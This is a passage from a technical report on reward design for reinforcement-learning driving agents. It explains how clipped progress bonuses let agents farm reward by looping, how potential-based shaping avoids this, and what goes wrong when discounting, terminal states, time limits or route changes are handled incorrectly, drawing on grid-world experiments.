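Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked through the same effect in a task with three states. The agent can go from state 1 to state 2 and on to the goal, or it can step back once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. If the backward step has zero reward and γ = 0.99, the direct path has the higher return only if the reward for the last step is at least about 50 times the reward for the step from 1 to 2. In their example, the ratio was about 1.6. They were studying imitation learning, in which a program infers the reward from demonstrations. The inferred reward in this case could never be negative, and they observed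 that this encourages agents to "move in loops" near the demonstrated states.

A time penalty is the obvious alternative. At 8.5 per second, it makes the total reward for circling at 8 m/s negative and leaves the 100-second trip with a total of 150. But if traffic stretches that trip to 150 seconds, the total falls to −275, and crashing immediately scores higher unless the crash penalty is larger than 275. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a simplified version of this choice. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or leave for a terminal state. It should stay if every step earns +1 and leave immediately if every step earns −1. A designer who adds a time penalty therefore needs to check for early crashes as well as loops.

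### What a clipped progress bonus pays

Now suppose the reward is 1 per metre of progress and there is no penalty for moving backward. A car that repeatedly drives 5 metres forward and 5 metres back at 2 m/s earns 5 every 5 seconds, or 1 per second. By the 300-second limit it has earned 300, well short of the 1,000 for finishing.

The same calculation works for any loop. Let Φ be a number that measures progress in each state, such as minus the remaining route length, and let ΔΦ be its change over one step. When the car completes a loop, Φ is back where it began, so the rises and the falls must be equal in size. Together they add up to Σ|ΔΦ|, so the rises alone add up to half of that. A clipped bonus pays for the rises and ignores the falls:

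reward for one loop = ½ Σ|ΔΦ|

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove this formula in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. The result is positive for every loop on which Φ changes at all, so with a clipped bonus the only safe loops are those on which progress stays constant. For the shuttle, Φ rises by 5 and falls by 5, so the formula gives half of 10, which is 5. A shuttle earns the bonus at a rate of half the car's speed however far it goes each way, so a designer can't fix the problem by making very short movements difficult.

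With discounting, repeating a loop of L steps forever earns at most ½ Σ|ΔΦ|/(1 − γᴸ). Khabibullaev and Dandekar apply this bound to an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells in a small grid. Each round takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118. At γ = 0.99, repeating it forever earns about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. The agent learned the task in none of their 20 training runs with such a bonus.

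Shuttling can be a problem even though it earns only 300, compared with 1,000 for finishing, because the car can't always finish. If an obstacle blocks the road, the car earns 1 per second by shuttling and nothing by waiting.

A likely crash has a similar effect. Suppose that if the car drives on, it crashes with probability p before making any progress, and that a crash carries a penalty of C. Driving on then has an expected reward of 1,000(1 − p) − pC. With no crash penalty, shuttling is better once p exceeds 70%. With a penalty of 1,000, it is better above 35%. An agent early in training may well crash that often, and can then get stuck shuttling.

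Designers have good reason to raise that penalty. Knox and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn equal reward. They did this for nine published rewards, and none of the resulting rates was lower than their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. A penalty high enough to correct this would make shuttling attractive at much lower risks, so designers should remove the clipped bonus before raising the penalty.

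Shuttling can also add reward to a successful trip. The car can shuttle for 200 seconds and then drive the route in the remaining 100, for a total reward of 1,200. Comparing only shuttling the whole time with driving the route without shuttling would miss this.

*ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long visual tasks, proves that a reward depending only on the progress before and after a step sums to zero around every loop exactly when it has the form h(after) − h(before) for some function h. This form is potential-based shaping without the discount. The paper adds that any reward without this form gives a positive total for repeating some cycle. That claim is too strong, because a flat penalty per step doesn't have this form either, and it gives every loop a negative total.

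At least one published driving reward comes close to passing this check. According to Knox and colleagues, the first CARLA paper used a weighted sum of changes in distance along the shortest path to the goal, speed, collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the other lane. On a loop without a collision, all five return to their starting values, so the total reward is zero, provided the distance term is negative when the car moves away from the goal.

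### Comparing two versions of one drive

Knox and colleagues describe a check that compares the return of a bad drive with the return of the same drive after only the bad behaviour is edited out. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. They propose this for behaviour seen in a trained agent, but a designer can also write the bad drive by hand.

For example, a car drives 500 metres at 10 m/s, circles a 400-metre block once at 8 m/s, and then drives the remaining 500 metres of its route. The edited version removes the loop and keeps everything else the same, including speed and smoothness, so any difference in reward comes from the loop. With a reward of 1 per metre driven, the drive with the loop earns 1,400 and the edited one earns 1,000. An arrival bonus would not change this difference, because both cars arrive.

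Knox and colleagues leave out discounting in such comparisons because they regard it as an aid to training, not as part of the task. For loops, both the discounted and undiscounted sums are worth calculating, since the agent usually trains on the discounted one. Suppose the bonus is 500 and γ is 0.99 per second. That bonus is above the 346 needed to beat a car that circles from the start, but the drive with the detour still returns about 841, compared with about 817 for the direct drive. The bonus would have to exceed about 669 for the direct drive to return more.

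The comparison is easy to explain to someone who doesn't know the mathematics, and it catches loops that happen once in the middle of a successful trip. But somebody has to imagine or observe the bad drive first.

### Loops nobody listed

The list of loops can also miss behaviors that nobody foresaw. Few people would have listed the Lego robot moving backwards by alternating left and right turns, or the boat timing its circles to hit targets as they reappeared.

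A computer can do some of the searching. The designer divides the map into a coarse grid of positions, headings and speeds, and records the reward and duration of each move between them. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) explains that finding the best cycle in such a network is basically equivalent to solving a decision problem without randomness. Karp's algorithm finds the cycle with the lowest average, so the designer first reverses the sign of the rewards. Its running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of moves. With 12,000 states and 60,000 moves, that is about 720 million elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. If moves differ in duration, the designer can guess the best reward per unit of time, subtract that rate times the duration from each move's reward, and check whether any cycle still has a positive total. Repeating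 this with better guesses narrows down the best rate.

The search covers only what the designer has put into the network, and other road users are hard to include. Min and colleagues, whose highway system is among the ten that Knox and colleagues documented, gave a reward of 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, a penalty of 0.25 for changing lane, and a reward that rose with speed. A car in the neighbouring lane could slow down, let the other vehicle pass, and overtake it again without changing lane. Nobody reported an agent doing this. Whether it would increase the total reward depends on how much speed reward the car loses while it drops back. That depends on the length of a time step, which the paper's first author did not know. A search of the map for closed paths would not find this loop, because the car keeps moving along the road.

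## Building a shaping reward that loops cannot farm

Potential-based shaping also guards against loops that nobody has listed, though only in the shaping part of the reward. For a potential Φ, such as minus the remaining route length, the designer adds at each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole drive, these shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total whatever the car does, so a car can't earn more from them by looping than by driving straight to its destination.

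### The 1999 theorem

Ng and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. They compare the task under its original reward R with the same task under R + F, and prove that if F has the potential form, the two have exactly the same best policies. (Porteus had a similar result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.)

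Φ can be any function of the state, but in the original theorem it stays fixed throughout training. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state, with no reward after it. A car that can circle forever breaks that condition, so undiscounted training needs a time limit that is part of the task.

The proof starts with Q(s, a), the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives an equation of the same form, with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to the value of any policy, so nearly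 best policies also stay nearly best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any change without the potential form makes a worse policy the best one in at least one task. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this means no other form is safe for all tasks, but another form may be safe for a particular one. The result therefore doesn't show that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, though people sometimes read it that way.

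*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows which moves are impossible but nothing else about how the world responds. The potential form is still the only safe one in this case, provided the agent might be able to choose between any two next states reachable from the same place. So knowing that a car can't jump across a river doesn't make other bonuses safe. The car can't farm a waypoint bonus that it can collect only once, but the bonus may still change which route the car prefers, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes.

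### Why every drive gets the same total

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the sum for an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T after T steps.

1. The shaping reward at step t counts for γᵗ of its face value, so the total is Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], with t running from 0 to T − 1.
2. Multiplying out the bracket gives Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ).
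3. Term by term, this is [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].
4. Everything from γΦ(s₁) to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The car's starting position fixes Φ(s₀) before the agent has done anything. In a drive that never ends, the other term shrinks to nothing, because γᵀ goes to zero while Φ stays bounded. In a drive that ends in a terminal state, it vanishes if the designer sets Φ to zero there. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), whether the car arrives, crashes, parks or circles, and only the original reward can rank those outcomes. (A time limit can leave a small remainder, which the next section takes up.)

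### A loop can still earn shaping reward

A common shorthand for this result is "a loop earns nothing," which is true without discounting. Course slides from Brown University (2024) correctly present it as intuition for that case, and *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) relies on it for tasks that use average reward per step. With discounting the shorthand is wrong, because single steps of a loop and the loop as a whole can both earn a positive reward.

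Suppose two points on a road have Φ = −0.5 and Φ = −0.4, and γ = 0.99. Driving forward from the first to the second earns 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.104. Driving back earns 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.4 = −0.095. The return leg comes one step later, so the loop's discounted sum is 0.104 − 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.00995, which is small but positive.

A car that repeats this loop forever collects 0.00995/(1 − 0.99²) = 0.5. This equals −Φ at the first point, and the car would collect the same total from any other behaviour, including driving to the destination, where Φ is zero. The table compares this total with the clipped bonus for a car that starts at the first point.

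| What the car does | Discounted total from shaping | Discounted total from clipped bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Drives forward and back for ever | 0.5 | 5.03 |
| Stays at the first point for ever | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drives forward once, then stays | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drives forward, then arrives on the next step | 0.5 | 0.496 |

Under the clipped bonus, driving back and forth earns about ten times as much as arriving. Under shaping it earns exactly the same.

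For a loop of L steps that starts at s₀, the discounted shaping rewards sum to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). If Φ is minus the distance to the destination, this sum is positive for every loop that starts short of the destination, so a designer who checks for loops with a positive total would reject a sound reward. To avoid this, the designer can leave correct shaping out of the sum and check only the original reward.

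Training charts can mislead in the same way, because many plot undiscounted totals. Without discounting, each round of the loop adds 0.104 − 0.095 = 0.009. After 1,000 steps the shuttling car has collected 4.5 in undiscounted shaping reward, while a car that arrives in two steps has collected 0.504. The agent maximises the discounted return, where shaping gives neither car an advantage.

### Constructing the reward

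The recipe for a driving task has five steps:

1. Write down the true reward separately: what arriving, crashing, breaking a traffic rule and taking time are each worth.
2. Set Φ to minus the length of the remaining legal route.
3. Scale Φ so that it is comparable with the true reward still to come.
4. Compute γΦ(next) − Φ(current) with the learner's own γ, once per decision.
5. Set Φ to zero at every terminal state.

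The true reward has to make driving to the destination the best policy without shaping, because shaping with Φ preserves the best policies even if they are undesirable. If the true reward is 1 per metre driven and circling gives the highest return, circling still gives the highest return after shaping, whatever Φ is. Designers often add speed terms to a reward as guidance. If speed isn't part of the goal, those terms should be removed, and Φ can provide the guidance instead.

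Measuring the remaining distance along a legal route matters because a car often can't drive straight towards its destination. A car 50 metres past its exit on a one-way road may have 800 metres still to go. The theorem also holds for straight-line distance, but that distance guides the agent less well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two in a 9 × 9 grid where the agent had to find the single opening in a line of lava. They scored learning from 0 to 1 by the area under the success curve. With the larger of the agent's two fields of view, ten runs averaged 0.84 with shortest-path distance, 0.45 with straight-line distance and 0.56 with no shaping. The advantage of shortest-path distance over no shaping was borderline with this field of view and clearer with the smaller one. On an easier grid with walls and no lava, neither distance helped. I expect the gap between the two distances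 to carry over to roads with medians and one-way streets, but the experiment didn't involve driving.

The agent doesn't have to see the map, because the cancellation works for every sequence of states, whatever the agent can observe. In those experiments, only the code that calculated the reward had access to the full grid, while the agent saw a small area in front of it. A later section covers how to measure a car's position on its route.

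For the scale, Ng and colleagues observe that the ideal Φ is the return of the best policy from each state, because the shaped task then has a value of zero everywhere and little is left to learn. That return isn't known in advance, but a rough estimate is enough to start with. In one of their grid worlds, each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, so they used minus the grid distance divided by 0.8, and also tried half of that. If a driving task gives a reward of −1 per second and traffic moves at about 10 m/s, the equivalent is Φ = −d/10, where d is the remaining route in metres. For a 1,000-metre route, that gives −100. With γ = 0.99 per second, the discounted return for the same trip is about −63, so the estimate is too steep for long routes.

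The γ in the shaping formula must match the one in the agent's own update rule, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states. Action repeat makes this easy to get wrong. If the simulator holds each action for four frames and the code sums shaping rewards calculated at every frame, but the learner discounts only once per decision, the potentials at the three intermediate frames no longer cancel. Around Φ = −0.5, they leave about 0.015 per decision, so a car that stays there forever collects an extra 1.5 on top of the 0.5 that every policy should get. Calculating the shaping reward once per decision, using the states before and after all four frames, avoids the problem.

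At the destination the remaining route is zero, so Φ is already zero. After a crash halfway, Φ has to be set to zero explicitly. The jump from −0.5 to 0 adds a reward of 0.5 at the crash, but it also gives the crash the same shaping total as every other outcome, so the separate crash penalty still discourages crashing. Grześ showed that other final values of Φ can make the agent prefer the wrong ending.

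A simple test catches most coding mistakes, including a clipped bonus and the action-repeat mistake. The designer records a drive, adds up the discounted shaping rewards that the learner received, and compares the total with γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The two should agree to within rounding error, whether the drive is direct or includes a detour.

### Leaving out the discount factor

A correct shaping reward can be positive even when a car stands still or moves backwards. Suppose a car is halfway along a 1,000-metre route, with Φ scaled to run from −1 to 0, and moves one metre per step. At γ = 0.99, a step forward earns about 0.006, standing still earns 0.005 and a step back earns 0.004. A designer who sees the reward for standing still may well drop γ and use Φ(next) − Φ(current) instead. Standing still then earns nothing, which seems more sensible. Language models that write reward code can produce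 the same formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* doesn't enforce the discount correction in its generated rewards and claims no guarantee for them.

The difference between the two formulas is easy to write down:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The shortcut is therefore proper shaping plus an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(next) at every step. When Φ is minus the remaining distance, this extra reward is a time penalty that grows with distance from the destination. It changes the true reward, so the theorem no longer applies.

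In the two-point example, driving back and forth forever earns about 0.05 under the shortcut, less than the 0.1 earned by driving forward once and staying there. Dropping γ causes a worse problem than loops if the designer still sets Φ to zero at a crash. The next table gives discounted shaping totals for a 1,000-metre route with Φ in metres, 10 metres per step and γ = 0.99.

| What the car does | With γ, Φ = 0 at any ending | Without γ, Φ = 0 at any ending | Without γ, Φ not reset at a crash |
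|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the destination | 1,000 | 634 | 634 |
| Waits at the start for ever | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The mixture in the middle column gives an immediate crash 366 more reward than a successful trip. A crash penalty of 100 would not reverse that without a substantial arrival bonus. If Φ is metres completed instead of minus metres remaining, the same mixture makes parking just short of the destination better than arriving, because resetting Φ to zero on arrival subtracts about 1,000 from the car's reward.

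The right-hand column shows the signed progress reward from the first section, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ. It favours arriving over waiting or crashing and is reasonable for many driving tasks, but it belongs in the true reward, where the designer has to weigh it against crash penalties and the other terms.

The shortcut makes no difference when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the extra negative reward adds up to at most the largest absolute value of Φ, so the shortcut is harmless if good and bad drives differ by more than that in discounted true reward. The effect is unlikely to be noticeable if Φ stays between −1 and 0 and the arrival reward is still worth 50 after discounting. It can matter if Φ is measured in metres and the true reward has penalties of 10 or 100.

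Using the wrong γ in the shaping term can be worse than leaving γ out. If a designer copies a term with γ = 0.95 into a learner that uses 0.99, each step adds an extra (0.95 − 0.99)Φ(next) to the reward, which is positive when the potential is negative. A car halfway along the route then gains an extra 0.02 per step, or a discounted total of 2 if it stays there forever. Φ ranges only from −1 to 0, so this is a strong incentive to stay away from the destination.

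### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, so any benefit has to come during learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for simple learners, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action. After every step it moves the estimate by a fraction of an error, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, minus the old estimate. Given the same experience, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same corrections at every step as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates.

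The two points from earlier show why. Suppose the true reward for driving forward is zero. The shaped learner starts with estimates of zero and receives 0.104, so its error is 0.104. The unshaped learner starts with −0.5 at the first point and −0.4 at the second, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × (−0.4) − (−0.5), which is also 0.104. Wiewiora shows by induction that the two learners' errors stay equal throughout learning. Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates behaves identically for both learners. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate and the usual ways of adding random exploration.

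Shaping gives the agent initial estimates of how good each place is, which experience then corrects. A larger Φ strengthens this initial bias without increasing the incentive to arrive. For a task small enough to store in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly and leaving the reward unchanged. He thought shaping might still be useful for continuous states, which are the norm in driving.

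The equivalence also implies that some potentials can slow learning. An agent whose starting estimates are below the true values may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once, while with optimistic estimates and no randomness the time is only polynomial. Setting Φ to minus the route length gives pessimistic estimates whenever a good drive has a positive return, for example because of an arrival bonus. Adding a constant c to Φ everywhere except at terminal states raises the starting estimates and lowers the shaping total of every drive that reaches a terminal state by exactly c, so the ranking of those drives doesn't change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found, on a 25 × 25 grid, that even an ideal potential helped only with suitable starting estimates, and proposed adapting the potential when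 changing those estimates is awkward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried such a constant for a different reason. On the easier of their two grids, with the smaller field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51–2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11–2.14), so the small reward for standing still seemed a likely cause. Adding 1 to the potential turned that reward into a penalty. Even so, 2 of 10 runs failed, compared with none without shaping, so the per-step reward can't be the whole explanation. The constant also weakened the signal at the goal, because the final step now included a penalty.

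These agents used neural networks, to which Wiewiora's proof doesn't directly apply. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. That's fair for a network, where a correction at one state changes the estimates at others, but it seems too harsh for a table, where two learners with the same action probabilities will also gather the same kind of experience. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a version for algorithms with a critic, a network that estimates the return from each state. If the shaped critic's estimate is exactly the unshaped one minus Φ, shaping doesn't change the learning signal. That requires zero potential at terminal states, correct handling of the time limit and no reward normalisation. The critic also has to learn that difference from what it can observe. A driving agent with one forward-facing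 camera may be unable to tell how much of its route remains, and then the shaping reward looks partly like noise.

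## Where potential-based shaping still fails

Potential-based shaping can't fix a base reward that favours circling, because it doesn't change which policies are best under that reward. In the earlier example of a 1,000-metre route with a reward of 1 per metre driven, driving to the destination had a discounted return of about 634 and circling had about 761. If the designer adds shaping, with Φ equal to minus the remaining metres and zero at every ending, both returns rise by exactly 1,000, so the return from circling is still about 127 higher.

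Shaping can hide the problem early in training. It steers the agent towards the destination, so the first successful drives may look like proof that the reward works, even though the agent can still discover circling later.

Published driving rewards often contain a term that can reward circling. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* has a speed term separate from its progress term. At 8 m/s, the speed term gives 0.36 of its full weight at every step, which adds up to a discounted return of 36 times the weight if the car keeps that speed forever and γ = 0.99. Replacing the progress term with perfect potential-based shaping would not remove this incentive. A direction check might not help either, because a car going round a block can face the correct way in every lane.

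Shaping also cannot give the agent a reason to arrive if the base reward doesn't provide one. If the base reward only penalises crashes, as it did for the hobbyist's robot car, circling safely still scores the same as arriving. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that the incentive to end in the goal state must come from the original reward.

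### Leftover potential at the end of an episode

Even with a sound base reward, the guarantee depends on how the code handles the last step. The shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the drive ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the code keeps those potentials, the second ending gets the higher shaped return whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as it does in training for practically every driving agent.

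Suppose a barrier closes the road, so the car can't reach its destination. It can pull over safely at 300 metres for a reward of 0, or hit the barrier at 900 metres for a penalty of 100. Let the potential Φ be the metres completed, with no discounting. If the code doesn't set Φ to zero when the episode ends, pulling over earns a total of 300 and crashing earns 900 − 100 = 800.

The potential itself has to be zero at the ending. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, is not enough. His 2017 paper explains that the potential of the state just before the ending is then left over instead. If the states just before the two endings are at 290 and 890 metres, crashing still scores 500 more.

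Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state is safe with or without discounting. Without discounting, any other constant also works if it is the same at every terminal state. With discounting, a constant C adds γᵀC to the return of an episode that ends at step T, which favours early endings if C is positive and late ones if it is negative.

### Time limits

A time limit can leave the same kind of remainder. Let Φ again be the metres completed, with no discounting. On a 1,000-metre route, a car that stops one metre short of the destination and waits for the time limit keeps 999 in shaping reward, while a car that arrives keeps none because arrival resets Φ to zero. With γ = 0.99 per second and a 300-second limit, the remainder shrinks to about 49, which can still exceed a small arrival bonus.

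If Φ is minus the remaining distance, the leftover term penalises the car for being far away when time runs out, which rewards a last-second dash. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated agent that could observe the remaining time and learned to jump forward just before the limit to gain distance. A car with a similar incentive might run a red light to get closer before time runs out.

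The advice on how to fix this appears contradictory. Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a training episode stops, including at a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* has the learner add its estimate of the reward still to come when the limit is artificial. The right potential at a time limit depends on whether the learner adds this estimate.

| How the drive stops | Learner adds an estimate of future reward? | Φ at the last state |
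|---|---|---|
| Arrival or crash | No | 0 |
| Time limit that belongs to the task | No | 0 |
| Time limit that only cuts training short | Yes | Its normal value |

Mixing the second and third rows causes double counting. Suppose a car is stationary halfway along the route, at Φ = −500, when an artificial time limit ends the drive. The correct shaping reward for the last step is 0.99 × (−500) + 500 = 5. If the code sets the final potential to zero, the reward is 500. The learner then adds its estimate of future reward, which shaping has already raised by about 500. The car therefore gains an extra 495 for timing out halfway, and would gain more for timing out further back.

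Apart from its effect on shaping, handling artificial limits as interruptions can improve training results. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that adding the estimate of future reward at time limits significantly improved results on simulated walking and running tasks, especially those in which agents often reached the limit. Those experiments didn't test shaping, but driving agents also reach time limits often, at least early in training.

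### When the route changes

Suppose a car misses a turn 500 metres from its destination. The navigation system plans a new route round the block, and the remaining distance jumps to 900 metres. If Φ is minus the remaining distance and there is no discounting, the shaping reward at the jump should be −400. The car earns the 400 back as it drives round the block, so the shaping rewards over the loop add up to zero.

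If the code doesn't subtract the 400, an otherwise safe shaping reward encourages circling, because the car collects 400 for going round the block and can then miss the turn again. At 8 m/s each round takes 50 seconds, so in 200 seconds the car collects 1,600, the same as it would from a reward for distance driven.

Code can omit the penalty for a missed turn in several ordinary ways. It may reset its stored "previous distance" to 900 when the new route arrives. It may measure both the old and new positions along the new route, which has the same effect. Or it may limit the size of any single reward. *CORAL* (2026), an urban driving system that uses lidar, normalises and clips its progress term to bound unusually large transitions. If a clip of this kind allowed at most 10 metres per step, the penalty for the missed turn would be 10 and the total reward for driving around the block would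 be 400, a net gain of 390 per round.

*CORAL* also switches its progress term off below 0.2 m/s to stop a stationary car from accumulating reward. Such a threshold can create a smaller loophole if it also removes the penalty for moving backwards. A car could then repeatedly reverse below that speed without penalty and earn reward for driving forward again, though it would gain reward very slowly this way.

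Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved a rule that handles changing routes. The shaping reward for moving from state s at time t to state s′ at time t′ is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Each potential keeps the value it had when the car was in that state. The cancellation then works as before, because the value added on arrival is the same one subtracted on departure, so the total depends only on the potential at the start. The code should store the last potential as a number and subtract that number at the next step, rather than recalculate it on the new route.

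Even when roadworks cause the detour, the deduction of 400 isn't a penalty in the long run, because the car recovers it by driving the extra 400 metres. If a designer waives the deduction because it seems unfair, the car gains a net reward from the detour. The sudden −400 may make learning noisier, but a smaller scale for Φ would reduce that.

On a fixed map, the designer can avoid this problem by setting Φ to minus the shortest legal driving distance to the destination from the car's current position and heading. A missed turn then moves the car to a state with lower potential but doesn't change Φ itself. The time-dependent rule is only necessary when the map changes, such as when a road closes, or when the planner's route depends on more than the car's current state.

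### How far the rule for changing potentials goes

Devlin and Kudenko tested their rule with deliberately unhelpful potentials. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest path took 41 steps, with −1 for each step and +100 at the goal. In one version, each state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random value's upper limit was the agent's current distance to the goal, which encouraged it to move away. Over 100 repetitions of each version, the agents still learned the 41-step path even though the potentials never converged, but they learned it more slowly than agents without shaping. The maze was small, and the agents used a table of estimates rather than a neural network.

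Bahrpeyma sets out several limits on the rule. Potentials must stay bounded and use only information available at the time, and the potential at the end of an episode can't depend on the action that led there. A potential may depend on the current route if the state description includes that route. If it depends on the learner's changing estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes the learner, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original driving task.

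Stored experience is the most practical of these problems. Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose the buffer contains a step from 510 to 500 metres, and a road closure later adds 400 metres to both distances. If the code updates only the second distance, the step appears to go from 510 to 900 metres and receives a shaping reward of −390. If it updates both, the step goes from 910 to 900 metres and receives +10.

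Updating both is sound for any one version of the potential, according to Bahrpeyma, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different rewards, and the 2012 proof doesn't show that it will cope with these changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) takes this approach in simulated robot-arm tasks. A model that interprets images is given pairs of camera pictures and judges which picture in each pair is closer to the goal. Another model learns a potential from these judgements, and the code recalculates the stored shaping rewards after every update.

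Designers can also try to convert any advice, such as "steer towards the middle of the lane", into a potential that changes over time. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) examines a method that learns such a potential from an arbitrary bonus. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the term left over at the start can differ between actions. The action with the highest shaped estimate may then not be the best one, so the agent has to correct for the initial potential when choosing. If a designer simply adds the converted advice to the reward, the 1999 guarantee may not apply.

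### The 2026 grid-world study

All the faults described so far change the agent's objective. Experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that learning can also fail when the shaping meets every requirement. Their preprint provides the most detailed evidence in this report on clipped bonuses and different distance measures.

The two 9 × 9 grids are the same as in the previous section. One has a wall and the other a line of lava, each with a single opening. The map changed at every reset. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent reached it, and episodes lasted at most 324 steps.

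The agent saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and had no memory. It learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) at γ = 0.99. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran each combination of task, view and reward ten times, for 160 runs of three million steps each. They fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests in advance.

The table gives the average learning score, from 0 to 1, and, in brackets, the number of runs out of ten that never learned. A dash marks a combination with no runs.

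| Shaping | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path distance | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Straight-line, lower beside lava | 0.47 (1) | – | – | – |
| Shortest-path, plus a constant of 1 | – | – | – | 0.61 (2) |
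| Clipped straight-line bonus | 0.00 (10) | – | 0.00 (10) | – |

All 20 runs with the clipped bonus failed. When the agents always took their highest-rated action, they looped in nearly every episode. Episodes that ran out of time collected 11.0–11.5 in undiscounted bonus, compared with 2.05–2.50 under correct shaping based on the same straight-line distance. Only the form of the bonus differed, so this is strong evidence that clipping was at fault.

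On the lava task, shortest-path shaping beat straight-line shaping with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons). By the end of training, the unshaped agent rarely died, but with the larger view it ran out of time in 22% of episodes, and 88% of those ended on the wrong side of the lava because it couldn't find the opening. Shortest-path shaping worked better because it rewards the agent for moving toward the opening, whereas straight-line shaping often rewards it for moving toward the lava.

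On the wall task, shaping could help little because unshaped agents already did well. With the smaller view, straight-line shaping slowed learning, even though the potential was formally correct. The difference was modest (0.12) but statistically clear (p = 0.002).

### Why shaping increased early deaths

With the 7 × 7 view, the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava was 22.5% without shaping, 28.9% with shortest-path shaping and 53.3% with straight-line shaping. With the smaller view, the shares were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%, in the same order. These comparisons were exploratory, but the differences are large and Khabibullaev and Dandekar had derived the effect beforehand.

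Potential-based shaping can mislead an untrained agent because the potential jumps to zero when an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives an immediate +0.5 under straight-line shaping, while the best step towards the goal gives only about +0.12. The discounted shaping totals are equal over a whole episode, because an agent that keeps going receives the rest in later steps. An untrained agent hasn't yet learned to expect those later rewards, so the lava can look like the better choice.

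Lowering the potential in cells beside the lava didn't help. The early death rate in those runs was 56.3%, and learning was no faster. The lower potential can't penalize dying, because the agent gets the lost potential back when it steps into the lava.

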